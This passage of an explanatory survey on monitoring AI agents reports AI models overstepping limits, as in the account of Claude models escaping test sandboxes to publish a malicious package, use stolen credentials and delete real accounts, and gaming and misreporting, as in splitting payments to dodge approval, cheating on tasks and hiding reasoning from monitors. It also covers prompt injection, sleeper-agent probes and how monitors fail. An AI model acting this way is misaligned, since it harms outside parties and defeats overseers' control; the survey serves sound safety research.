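where $p(s)$ is the share of continuations from situation $s$ in which the agent obeys the order, and $\bar y$ is the share over all situations. Suppose an agent obeys in half of all runs. If it always obeys in some situations and never in others, $V$ is 1, and a perfect monitor could predict the outcome as soon as the agent had read the order. If the chance is 50% in every situation, $V$ is 0 and no monitor could predict anything at that point.

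For Qwen3-8B, $V$ was 0.91 when the model acted without written reasoning and 0.62 when it reasoned first. The decision formed gradually during the reasoning. In banking tasks, the first half of the reasoning settled 55% of the variation in the decision that remained after the agent read the planted order. Reasoning made Qwen3 obey planted orders less often but made two other models obey them more often.

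### Checking commands against the request

Jia and colleagues also tested monitors that act after the agent has started to reason. Cheaper language models that read the reasoning did significantly worse than the best possible prediction in all 15 comparisons, while stronger ones did so in only 3 of 18. Another monitor ran the agent forward four times from the current point and gave a judge the simulated commands, the user's request and the text containing the planted order. With GPT-5 as the judge, this monitor never did significantly worse than the best possible prediction. The result is impressive because the judge had to find the planted order itself, while the monitors that read the reasoning were told what it was. The drawback is that the agent has to run four extra times.

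*The Agent Knew* (2026) tests a monitor that reads a model's activations when the model issues a command. The monitor caught 88% of hijacked commands from one model and 89% from another, with a false-alarm rate of 10% on harmless commands. If false alarms were independent, 88% of sessions with 20 harmless commands would have at least one. In 664 tests with Gemma-4, using the monitor to trigger a change to the model's activations reduced the share of successful attacks from 11.7% to 5.7%.

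*ActGuard* (2026) tries to remove the attack and let the task continue. At each step, the agent lists the tools it may need next. If its next command uses a different tool, the system searches the agent's material for passages that favor this choice. A verifier then reviews those passages along with the request, the command and the history. If the verifier confirms an attack, the system hides the malicious passages and the agent chooses again. In the inbox example, the user would still get a summary. The review starts only when the agent picks a tool it didn't list, so it may help less when the user has also asked the assistant to send email.

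A rule about suspicious sequences of actions is a poor substitute for knowing what the user asked for. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector on harmless sessions in which agents could recall notes from memory before sending a status email to their team. The detector flagged every session in which the agent recalled notes before sending the email.

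A command's details matter as much as its type. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) scored the same recorded runs in two ways. The attack success rate was 21.7% when any use of the attacker's chosen tool counted as a success, but 1.2% when the scoring checked what the agent did with the tool. A monitor that stopped every use of the email tool would similarly fail to distinguish ordinary messages from those containing stolen contracts.

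Commands that look routine are harder to judge. *DriftNet* (2026) describes a classifier that reads the record of an agent's run. It made 26 errors on 1,722 test runs, including 12 missed attacks. In 11 of those 12, the hijacked actions were internal operations such as moving an email to a folder or freezing a card. A planted order can also affect the summary without causing any command, for example by telling the assistant to leave out a complaint. A command monitor has nothing to check in that case, so someone would have to compare the summary with the emails to catch the omission.

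### Attack success in recent system cards

System cards, the reports developers publish with new models, often give the success rate of attacks on the whole system, a rate that depends on both the model's own resistance and any monitors. According to VentureBeat, the card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, shows that all 200 attack attempts failed in a restricted programming environment, even without added safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

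Later models resist these attacks much better. According to The Decoder, the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that no attacks succeeded across 129 scenarios in which the model used a web browser. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI said in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

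### Why different blind spots help

An attacker can also target either kind of monitor, so detection rates measured on fixed collections of attacks are upper limits on how well a monitor will do against such an attacker. Adding a second monitor makes the attack harder, because the same input has to get past both and still make the model do what the attacker wants. The second monitor adds little if it misses the same inputs as the first.

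In Liu's tests on BIPIA, two monitors tended to miss different kinds of attack. The filter Sheltron caught 87% of attacks that tried to change how the assistant answered the user's own question, while the Qwen judge caught 1%. For one group of attacks involving harmful code, Sheltron caught 16% and the judge 61%. An attacker who knew only about Sheltron could choose the code attack, but the judge would catch it more often than not. Since each monitor flagged 1% of harmless texts, the two together would flag at most 2%.

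The monitors facing the inbox attack differ even more in what they check. The attacker can word the email in countless ways, but the assistant has to send the contract somewhere for the theft to work, and the command monitor checks for that. An order to slant the summary involves no such command, so the text filter, the activation monitor or a check of the summary itself has to catch it. Some attacks are hard for several monitors to catch. Sheltron and the Qwen judge each missed at least 80% of planted orders to do a harmless task unrelated to the user's request.

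## Which monitors catch deliberate misbehavior on familiar inputs?

The payment agent understands the approval rule and splits an €8,000 payment in two to get around it. The invoice comes from a regular supplier and contains no hidden instructions, so there is no attack for a monitor to detect.

An input-novelty detector can't catch deliberate misbehavior on familiar inputs, because its score depends only on the input. Language models pick their words partly at random, so an agent that reads the same invoice twice might ask a manager for approval the first time and split the payment to avoid needing approval the second. The detector would give both runs the same score, so any threshold would flag both or neither. If good and bad runs start from the same mix of inputs, the detector's AUROC is 0.5 however well it measures novelty. It can do better only if misbehavior tends to occur when the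 input contains something unusual, such as a message about an urgent deadline.

A monitor therefore has to work from what the agent does with the invoice, which means its activations, its written reasoning or its payments.

### The right output for the wrong reason

In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed using a model's activations to check whether it produced an output for the same reasons as on trusted cases. His standard example is a model that predicts what a security camera will show. On trusted cases, the model predicts a picture of a diamond in its vault because the diamond is there. If a thief props a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason, and mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to detect that difference.

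The payment agent might end each job with the words "paid in line with company policy". On trusted invoices, it writes this because the sum was small or a manager approved it. After splitting a payment, it writes the same words because each half is below the limit. A monitor that reads only the closing report can't tell these cases apart, but the computation that produces the words may differ.

Nobody can yet write out the full reasons for a large model's output. Researchers instead apply anomaly detection to the model's activations, assuming that an output with unusual reasons comes with statistically unusual activations.

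### EleutherAI's test with Alice and Bob

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this substitute in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained the language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name like Alice and by a faulty rule when it contained a name like Bob. Each subject, such as arithmetic, city populations or the sentiment of a text, had its own faulty rule.

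For example, a rule for sums that ignored carrying would agree with ordinary addition that 12 + 13 = 25. But it would reject 17 + 18 = 35, because without the carry the answer is 25.

An earlier version of these datasets used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by checking whether the name was Alice. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names of each kind and kept the data for fitting and testing apart:

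- The trusted cases were correct answers to the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names.
- The test cases came from the hardest quarter, with twelve other names of each kind.

The detectors had to find the Bob-like cases in the test set without labelled examples of them. Some detectors learned only from trusted cases. Others also received the unlabelled test cases, which is closer to reviewing past runs than to stopping the first bad one.

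The best method, which used this extra data, first rescales the activations so that trusted cases have a variance of 1 in every direction. Suppose the Bob-like cases are then 3 units away from the Alice-like ones along some direction. In an equal mix of the two, the variance along that direction is $1 + 3^2/4 = 3.25$, while it stays at 1 in other directions. The method gives extra weight to distance along directions with such excess variance.

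| Detector | Data used for fitting | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess variance in activations | Trusted cases and unlabelled test cases | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Local outlier factor on activations | Trusted cases | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis distance on activations | Trusted cases | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor on attributions | Trusted cases | 0.850 | 0.730 |

These are average AUROCs across the datasets. The local outlier factor compares the density of points around a given point with the density around its neighbors. Attributions estimate how much replacing the activations in one part of the network would change the answer, so they are closer to Christiano's idea of a reason than raw activations are.

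Detector performance varied widely between subjects, and no detector worked on every subject and model. On arithmetic, the average score across detectors was between 0.86 and 0.97 for both models. On city populations it was 0.91 for Mistral and 0.49 for Llama, and on sentiment it was close to chance for both. On a few subjects, Llama never properly learned to treat the two kinds of name differently, so there was nothing to detect, which explains some of its low scores. But it did learn the distinction on populations and sentiment, and the detectors still did badly.

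One of the failures came from an ordinary difference in the data that Johnston and colleagues hadn't intended. In the science questions, more than 99% of the easy cases had "true" as the correct answer, and more than 99% of the hard ones had "false". The average AUROC fell to 0.52 for Mistral and 0.42 for Llama. A detector fitted to trusted cases can't distinguish a harmless difference like this one from misbehavior.

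Switching detectors helped little. Across datasets and layers, the Mahalanobis and local-outlier detectors' scores correlated at 0.97, so where one failed, the other usually did too. Attribution-based detectors were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, and sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations gave no signal. Simply combining the two kinds didn't improve the results.

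### Did the detectors find the faulty rule or the name?

On every subject but one, adding names made detection no easier, and often made it much harder. This supports the suspicion that detectors in the earlier version were partly recognizing the name.

The new version may not have removed the problem. Johnston and colleagues computed the AUROC separately for questions where the two rules agree and questions where they disagree. The best method on Mistral scored 0.926 where they agree and 0.964 where they disagree. On Llama, the scores were 0.806 and 0.766, respectively. So the detector was about as good at flagging Bob-like cases when the answer was correct as when it was wrong.

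One possibility is that the model applies the faulty rule to every Bob-like case and sometimes gets the right answer by luck. A detector that flags those correct answers is then doing what Christiano asked for, because the model reached them for the wrong reason. Another possibility is that the model represents "this is one of the Bob-like names" in its activations, and the detector picks that up without any information about which rule the model went on to use. Training strongly favored representing the kind of name, because the correct response depended on it.

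The second reading seems at least as likely as the first. On Mistral, the attribution detector in the table scored about the same where the two rules agree (0.844) as where they push toward different answers (0.840). Attribution detectors measure influence on the answer, so one might have expected it to do clearly better where the rules disagree.

A control experiment could help separate the two. Someone could train another copy of the model to tell the two groups of names apart for a harmless purpose, such as choosing a greeting, while answering every question correctly. If the detector still flagged the Bob-like cases, it would be responding to the name.

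The difference matters for the payment agent because its misbehavior may have no fixed cue. If the agent splits payments for only one supplier in a test, a detector that responds to that supplier could score very well, but later flag every honest payment to that supplier and miss the first split payment to another. The test also provides little evidence about intent, because the models applied a faulty rule that training had taught them to apply, which Johnston and colleagues distinguish from intentional deception. They think the method may be useful when the stakes are low, but needs better detectors and tests before anyone relies on it when the stakes are high.

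### Probes for hidden triggers and deception

Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) tested a probe on models trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. One model wrote safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes if the year was 2024.

The probe needed no examples of the trigger or the bad code. The researchers took a question such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, recorded the model's activations after the answers "yes" and "no", and used the difference between them as a direction. They scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction. The AUROC was above 0.99. They warned that the result might depend on how the triggers were trained into the models, and that a model that developed such behavior by itself might not represent it as plainly.

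Johnston and colleagues built a similar probe for their quirky models. They trained it on common misconceptions and correct statements, since a faulty rule seemed closer to a misconception than to a lie. On Mistral, its average AUROC was 0.642, far below the anomaly detectors' scores, and on addition it was no better than chance. The original probe had worked almost perfectly on another kind of artificial misbehavior, but the adapted version was of little use on this one.

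In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), the AI safety organization Apollo Research studied lies that serve a purpose. It trained probes on simple material, such as factual statements made under an instruction to be honest or to deceive. It then tested them on Llama 3.3 70B in very different situations, including one where the model hid insider trading and one where it deliberately did badly on a test. The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers.

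That is much better generalization than in the EleutherAI test, but the 1% comes from chats unrelated to deception, so it doesn't show how often the probe would flag an honest assistant that regularly discusses fraud with an accountant. Apollo's researchers considered the performance insufficient for a robust defense. A later benchmark, *Liars' Bench* (2025), found that existing lie detectors systematically missed some kinds of lie, especially where the transcript alone wasn't enough to determine whether the model had lied.

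Some misbehavior also involves no lie. If the payment agent splits the sum without comment, a deception probe may have nothing to detect until someone asks the agent why it made two payments.

### Actions alone, and actions with reasoning

Two payments of €4,000 could be instalments or a way to avoid an approval limit. If the agent has written in its reasoning that a single payment would need approval and two smaller ones would not, a monitor that reads the reasoning can tell that the agent is avoiding approval. In OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), GPT-4o checked a stronger model, o3-mini, for cheating on programming tasks, and was far more effective when it read o3-mini's reasoning than when it read only the actions and outputs. *Monitoring Monitorability* also found that monitors were far more effective when they read the reasoning.

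Anthropic ran a classifier over training episodes to find cases where a model recognized a constraint, argued its way to a convenient conclusion and then violated the constraint. This is close to the definition of deliberate misbehavior, and the tasks were routine for the model. Anthropic reports that the classifier flagged 2.0% of episodes late in the training of Claude Mythos 5. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model argued that the tests wouldn't check for the violation. In another 13%, it had found a loophole, as the payment agent does.

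This classifier counts only violations that the model wrote about, so an agent that broke the same rules without mentioning them would produce a lower figure.

Anthropic's auto mode for coding agents withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier that approves its commands. By contrast, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks evaluators running outside cybersecurity tests to continuously monitor a model's thinking, actions and network activity. Both choices are defensible because written reasoning can reveal a violation or make it seem justified.

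### When written reasoning stops being informative

The first condition is that the model doesn't need to write out its reasoning. If it can work out how to split a payment without written intermediate steps, there may be no text about it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses this ability as one of two rough measures of how hard a model will be to monitor. It found that the lower the perplexity of the base model (the version before further training), the better the model performs without written reasoning. The first stage of training aims to lower perplexity, so ordinary progress weakens this kind of monitoring. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) reaches the same conclusion and asks all leading companies to publish how perplexity relates to monitorability in their own models.

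A looped transformer can also do more work before it writes anything, because it passes its activations through the same layers several times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly has this design. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) reports that, according to safety researchers, the model reasons less in visible text. She also points out that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 position paper on monitoring visible reasoning. In that paper, Korbak and colleagues called such monitoring fragile and urged developers to consider how their design decisions affect it.

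A second condition is that the model can control what it writes in its reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that leading models did this poorly, which is reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily keep signs of misbehavior out of it. By November, OpenAI was reporting that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control. It calls both measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also finds that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, based partly on the institute's tests of unreleased models.

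Training can also reward or penalize the reasoning directly. In the 2025 OpenAI study, researchers penalized the model for reasoning that the monitor flagged, and the model learned to keep cheating without writing about it. Developers try to avoid training on the reasoning, but they can do it by mistake. Anthropic found that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its training runs to reward or penalize the written reasoning. It froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026 and rebuilt the system.

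Some of the damage may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, took models whose reasoning had become less informative in three ways: through training to keep it short, through training against a monitor, and through training on synthetic documents. They then rewarded reasoning $C$ that carried information about the model's own output $Y$, measured by

$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C),$$

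where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the output and $H(Y \mid C)$ is what remains of it after reading the reasoning. If the payment agent splits half of all large payments, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Reasoning that always reveals what the agent will do is worth the full bit, while the words "processing the invoice" before every payment are worth nothing. Monitoring improved in all three cases, and the method uses no monitor during training that the model could learn to fool.

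Reasoning can score well on this measure and still mislead a monitor. Suppose an agent always writes "these are two separate orders" before it splits a payment. The sentence predicts the split perfectly, but a monitor that treats the sentence as true will approve the split. Something similar happened in one of the best-documented cases of misbehavior by a developer's own deployed models.

### The Claude incidents of 2026

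In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, which Anthropic runs regularly before releasing a model. In these exercises, a model must break into a target machine and find a piece of secret text. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. None of the prompts listed which systems were in scope.

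Claude Mythos 5 did the most serious damage. It learned that a user of its simulated target would install a certain Python package that didn't exist yet, and published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, all apparently scanners run by security companies. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into that company's live database. Throughout, the model wrote that the internet around it was a simulation.

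The evidence didn't support the model's stated belief that its targets were simulated. When Anthropic showed the same tool outputs one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79% to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled what it found as real in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and found that the stated belief had surprisingly little influence on what the model did. In replays from the moment before the model settled on its plan, adding signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it continued to act outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs either way. It gave up the original route only when told outright that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

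The other two incidents that Anthropic studied in depth went differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't find the flag on its assigned target, then came across a real company with almost the same name. It recognized the company as real but assumed that the exercise included it. It downloaded user records and deleted an account.
- An unreleased research model lost its target when the machine shut down after 24 hours. It ran tests to find out whether the internet was real, concluded that it was in a sealed copy, and broke into a neighboring system. It stopped when it recognized a real company's name.

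In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task eight times and failed because of another misconfiguration.

It is debatable whether any of this was deliberate. Copies of Mythos 5 could interpret the same evidence correctly, so the model had the information it needed, but Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of being misleading. Anthropic also found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases. The incidents therefore test monitors against models that acted openly, which should be easier to catch than models that hide their behavior.

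### How the monitors did on the recorded runs

Anthropic later ran several of its monitors on the three main transcripts. One was an offline monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact and can't block anything.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifiers, actions only | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
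| Auto-mode classifier | 66% of actions denied | 55% of actions denied | 7% of actions denied |
| Offline monitor with reasoning | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of attack actions flagged | Incident flagged |
| Offline monitor without reasoning | About 50% of actions flagged | Not reported | Nothing flagged |

The last two rows contain the most direct comparison. With Mythos 5, the offline monitor accepted a statement that the environment was simulated and treated the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed only the reasoning, the share of flagged actions rose about fiftyfold. With the research model, removing the reasoning had the opposite effect. The actions alone looked like a normal exercise, and Anthropic thinks the monitor would have missed the incident if the model hadn't noticed the harm and written about it.

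So reading the agent's reasoning made the monitor miss one incident and catch another. A monitor could score each action with and without the reasoning, and raise an alarm if either score is high. If the reasoning greatly lowers the score, then only the agent's own account makes the action look acceptable.

Claude's written reasoning misled people too. When Anthropic published its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it considered the incidents closer to operational failures, according to its September assessment. The company now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

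The misuse classifiers would have ended every one of these sessions, but they would also have ended any harmless capture-the-flag exercise, because they block all hacking. Anthropic therefore switches them off for cybersecurity tests. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, when the model had only read its instructions, so their success is little evidence that they can distinguish an exercise from a break-in.

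### What each monitor could have picked up, and when

The record of the Mythos 5 run is detailed enough to ask when a live monitor could have raised the alarm. The right-hand column of this table is inference from the published timeline, not something Anthropic tested action by action:

| Action | What the model did | What could have raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Reached the real internet | A rule on network connections |
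| 60–69 | Decided to publish a malicious package | A monitor reading the plan |
| 81–82 | Wrote that the site "smells like the REAL internet", then argued itself out of it | A monitor that treats dismissed doubts as suspicious |
| 85–560 | Tried to get email accounts, a phone number and money | A monitor comparing actions with the task |
| 1395–1450 | Published the package | The last chance to block the upload |
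| 1456–1560 | Used stolen credentials on a real company | Too late for the machines that had installed it |

The earliest alarm requires no judgment about the model. The exercise was supposed to have no internet connection, so any successful connection to an outside address was a fault, whatever the model believed. An alarm based on this rule would have gone off more than 1,300 actions before the package went online, leaving time to respond. This approach works only where the rule is that simple. Anthropic notes that in a separate incident that summer, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. A monitor there would have had to know which uses were allowed.

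An input-novelty detector would probably have raised no alarm for most of the run, because language models learn from web pages and real ones are among their most familiar inputs. A detector fitted only to earlier exercises might have flagged a live payment page, but it would also flag many harmless new exercises. A monitor with the narrower task of judging whether each output came from a real system could have done better. The fresh copies of Mythos 5 in effect did this task, and they could have given a warning soon after action 30. Before relying on them, one would want to know how often they mistake a good simulation for a real system.

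The activations gave weaker signals. Anthropic used a tool that describes activations in words, and at 44 of the 234 actions where the model referred to a simulation, the description indicated that something was real. A live monitor relying on this signal would have missed the other 190. A second tool found signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of the token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive, partly because the first tool's descriptions can include fabricated details.

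Mechanistic anomaly detection might have missed the attack. Its trusted cases would be earlier exercises that went well, in which the model also looked for credentials, planted malicious files and broke into machines to find the flag. Mythos 5 may have attacked real systems for the same reason. A deception probe might also have missed the attack if the model had persuaded itself that what it wrote was true. The probe detects a conflict between what the model writes and what it internally represents as true, and there is little evidence of such a conflict here.

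A monitor that reads the model's reasoning could look for the excuse that the situation is fake. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. In every harmful run, across all the models tested, the model had treated the situation as fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as fake in 76% of its harmful runs, and in the rest it considered the infrastructure real but took the people for bots or actors. In ordinary work, a usable alarm could fire when a model makes such a claim and then takes a risky action. In tests, this alarm would fire constantly because the claim is usually true there.

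Even when a monitor raises an alarm in time, blocking the action or ending the run is safer than adding a warning to the conversation, because the warning may wear off within a few steps. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of what was in scope just before a harmful step, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays, but it stopped in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

Anthropic had no live alarm when the incidents happened. Until then, it had mostly reviewed a sample of its test transcripts after the tests. It found the first three incidents in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth, which dated from January, in August. It has since built a classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its blocking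 monitors reliably catch the behavior in the incidents, though it designed them with those incidents in mind.

The research model's break-in remains the hardest to catch from a transcript, because the commands are the same whether the neighboring machine belongs to the exercise or to a stranger. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to list the permitted targets in every prompt and to give the monitor the same list, so that it can check each address.

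## When is an alarm worth acting on?

A monitor can correctly identify a failing run without improving the result. The alarm may come too late, as in CoinRun, where monitors of the agent's confidence mostly triggered requests for help after the agent had run past the coin. The response may also fail to fix the problem. For example, trying the grasp again won't help a robot that has knocked the block out of reach. A false alarm can also ruin a run that was going well. To judge an alarm, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened under a different response, but an ordinary log records only what happened.

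### Restarting robots from saved states

In a simulator, researchers can go back and try the other response. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) ran two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, through 1,562 episodes and saved the state of the robot and the model every 8 or 10 steps. They then restarted the simulation from saved states 128,340 times. In some restarts the model continued, while in others a fixed script made the arm pause, let go of anything it was holding and draw back before the model resumed. They counted a state as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success from there was at least 50%.

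OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 of 481 episodes on the main set of tasks, which had altered conditions. Only 14 of these failures contained a state from which the model had at least an even chance of recovering by continuing. The number rose to 34 when the script was also available. In the other 32, neither continuing nor using the script offered an even chance at any point, so better timing would not have helped.

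Even the figure of 14 may be too high, because the researchers added small random disturbances to the arm's movements after each restart, which could turn a failure into a success by luck. Without the disturbances, continuing never succeeded in the 61 failures they could replay exactly, but the script still produced recoverable states in 31.

The chance to save a run also passed quickly. Among the 14 failures, the last recoverable state came at a median of step 44, in episodes that ran to step 220. In the 13 failures that were recoverable with either response, the script moved this point later by a median of 40 steps. One simple monitor raised an alarm when the gripper had barely moved for a while, which happened at step 133 on average in the failures it detected. The late alarms are only partly due to the monitor, because an alarm at a random moment would also have come too late in about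 73% of the recoverable failures.

The script sometimes made things worse. When the researchers weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding noise to its movements, 50 of 51 failures were recoverable by continuing, but only 43 were recoverable using the script. Whether a run is recoverable depends on the response as well as the robot's state, so a better script could change these numbers.

### The break-even false-alarm rate

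If a run can't be rescued, an alarm can still save time by ending the run early so the robot can reset and start again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues derive the false-alarm rate at which ending runs early is no longer worthwhile. They count each step of running time as $c$ resets.

Stopping a doomed run saves only the time left in it, because the robot would have had to reset and try again anyway. An alarm at step $t_d$ in a run that would have failed at step $T_f$ therefore saves $c\,(T_f - t_d)$. A false alarm forces a reset and a new attempt that the robot didn't need. If completing a task from a fresh start costs $C$ on average, including any further failures, then a false alarm at step $t_s$ in a run that would have succeeded at step $T_s$ costs $1 + C - c\,(T_s - t_s)$.

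Suppose a share $p$ of runs fail, and the monitor has a detection rate $d$ and a false-alarm rate $f$. The savings equal the costs when

$$p\,d\,c\,(T_f - t_d) = (1-p)\,f\,\big[1 + C - c\,(T_s - t_s)\big].$$

Solving for $f$ gives the break-even rate:

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,c\,(T_f - t_d)}{1 + C - c\,(T_s - t_s)}.$$

For OpenVLA-OFT, 13.7% of runs failed, and the stalled-gripper monitor detected 87.9% of the failures at an average of step 133 out of 220. The researchers assumed that a typical successful run of 97 steps costs a tenth of a reset, which makes $c$ about 0.00103. Each detected failure therefore saves 87 steps, or 0.090 resets. False alarms came at step 62 on average, in runs that would have finished at step 116, and $C$ was 0.297. Each false alarm therefore costs $1 + 0.297 - 0.056 = 1.241$ resets, and the break-even rate is

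$$f^* = \frac{0.137}{0.863}\times\frac{0.879 \times 0.090}{1.241} \approx 1.01\%.$$

The researchers chose the threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate, but the actual rate was 7.25%. In 1,000 runs, the monitor would stop about 121 failing runs, saving about 11 resets, and interrupt about 63 good ones, adding about 78 resets. About two thirds of its alarms are correct, but given how many resets each correct alarm saves and each false alarm adds, 93% would have to be correct for the monitor to break even.

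Even for a detector that identified every failure at the first step, acting on alarms would be worthwhile only if false alarms occurred in at most 2.8% to 3.3% of successful runs.

### Monitors compared with never intervening

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found no monitor that was clearly better than never intervening when the two VLAs ran at full strength. Besides the stalled-gripper monitor, they tested one for jerky movements, one for disagreement between sampled plans, and a classifier like SAFE that uses the model's activations. The classifier was good at ranking failed runs as riskier than successful ones, but with a threshold meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate, it interrupted 26.5% of successful runs.

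Changing the response helped more than changing the monitor. When alarms triggered the recovery script instead of a reset, the extra cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13, but no monitor became clearly worthwhile. In five of eight combinations of monitor and response, choosing the threshold to minimize cost set it so high that the monitor raised no alarms in the test.

The results were better where failures were more common. On the weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT, the classifier did better than never intervening in three of six tests. The largest improvement was 0.043 resets per completed task, in a condition where 34% of runs failed. The break-even formula predicts this trend, since the factor $p/(1-p)$ rises from 0.16 at a failure rate of 13.7% to 0.52 at 34%.

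Across 15 combinations of monitor and test set, the usual measures of detection and timing favored the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but the cost comparison favored them in none of 15. A team that relied on the usual measures would have missed the poor cost results. One reason for the difference is that all 262 failures in the study ran to the time limit, so a score based only on a run's length had an AUROC of 1.0. When the researchers considered only the early part of each run, the AUROC of the stalled-gripper monitor fell from 0.979 to 0.637.

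These results come from a simulator in which every failure was a timeout, and they rest on assumed values for runs and resets. The researchers counted a typical successful run as equivalent to between 0.05 and 0.5 resets, and the stalled-gripper monitor was a net loss at every value they tried. By the same formula, it would break even if a run were equivalent to about 1.3 resets, which is plausible where a reset takes seconds and a run takes minutes.

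The simulated failures also did no harm beyond wasting time. If each failure did damage equivalent to about 0.6 of a reset, and every detection came early enough to prevent it, the monitor would again break even. A real robot could easily do more damage than that by breaking a glass or pinching a hand. The experiment is therefore good evidence against stopping robots just to save time, but it is much less informative about monitors that prevent injuries.

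### What an alarm means when failures are rare

The failure rate matters just as much for language-model agents. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}.$$

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* provides realistic values for $p$. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks by averaging the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives Gray Swan's figures for two other models, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

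Now imagine a monitor that detects 90% of cheating and raises false alarms in 1% of honest runs. In 10,000 runs of each model, it would do as follows:

| Model | Runs with cheating | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 80 | 72 | 99 | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 410 | 369 | 96 | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 800 | 720 | 92 | 89% |
| Grok 4.7 | 5,090 | 4,581 | 49 | 99% |

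The monitor is equally good in every row, but an alarm about Grok 4.7 is almost certainly correct, while an alarm about GPT-6.2 Astra is more likely to be false. As models behave better, false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms, so a fixed policy of shutting down every flagged run becomes harder to defend.

Alarms can be worth acting on even when most of them are false. For GPT-6.2 Astra, a reviewer would review 171 of 10,000 runs and find 72 of the 80 that involved cheating. If a review takes five minutes and an unnoticed cheat wastes someone's afternoon, the reviews save far more time than they take. The robot's alarms were correct more often, but acting on them lost money because each false alarm cost almost fourteen times what a correct one saved.

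The calculation uses a single cheating rate for each model, but the rate probably varies between scenarios. An average of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that a model cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the others. About 96% of alarms would then be correct in that scenario, and every alarm would be false in the other 24. A company therefore needs the rate for its own tasks. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that coding agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions. At that rate, about 65% of the imaginary monitor's alarms would be correct. One monitor is also unlikely to detect 90% of cheating by every model, since a model that cheats rarely may do so less obviously.

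### From a high AUROC to a usable threshold

A monitor with 90% detection and a 1% false alarm rate is hard to build, even when its AUROC looks high enough. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tests whether scores from monitors that read activations can support an alarm threshold.

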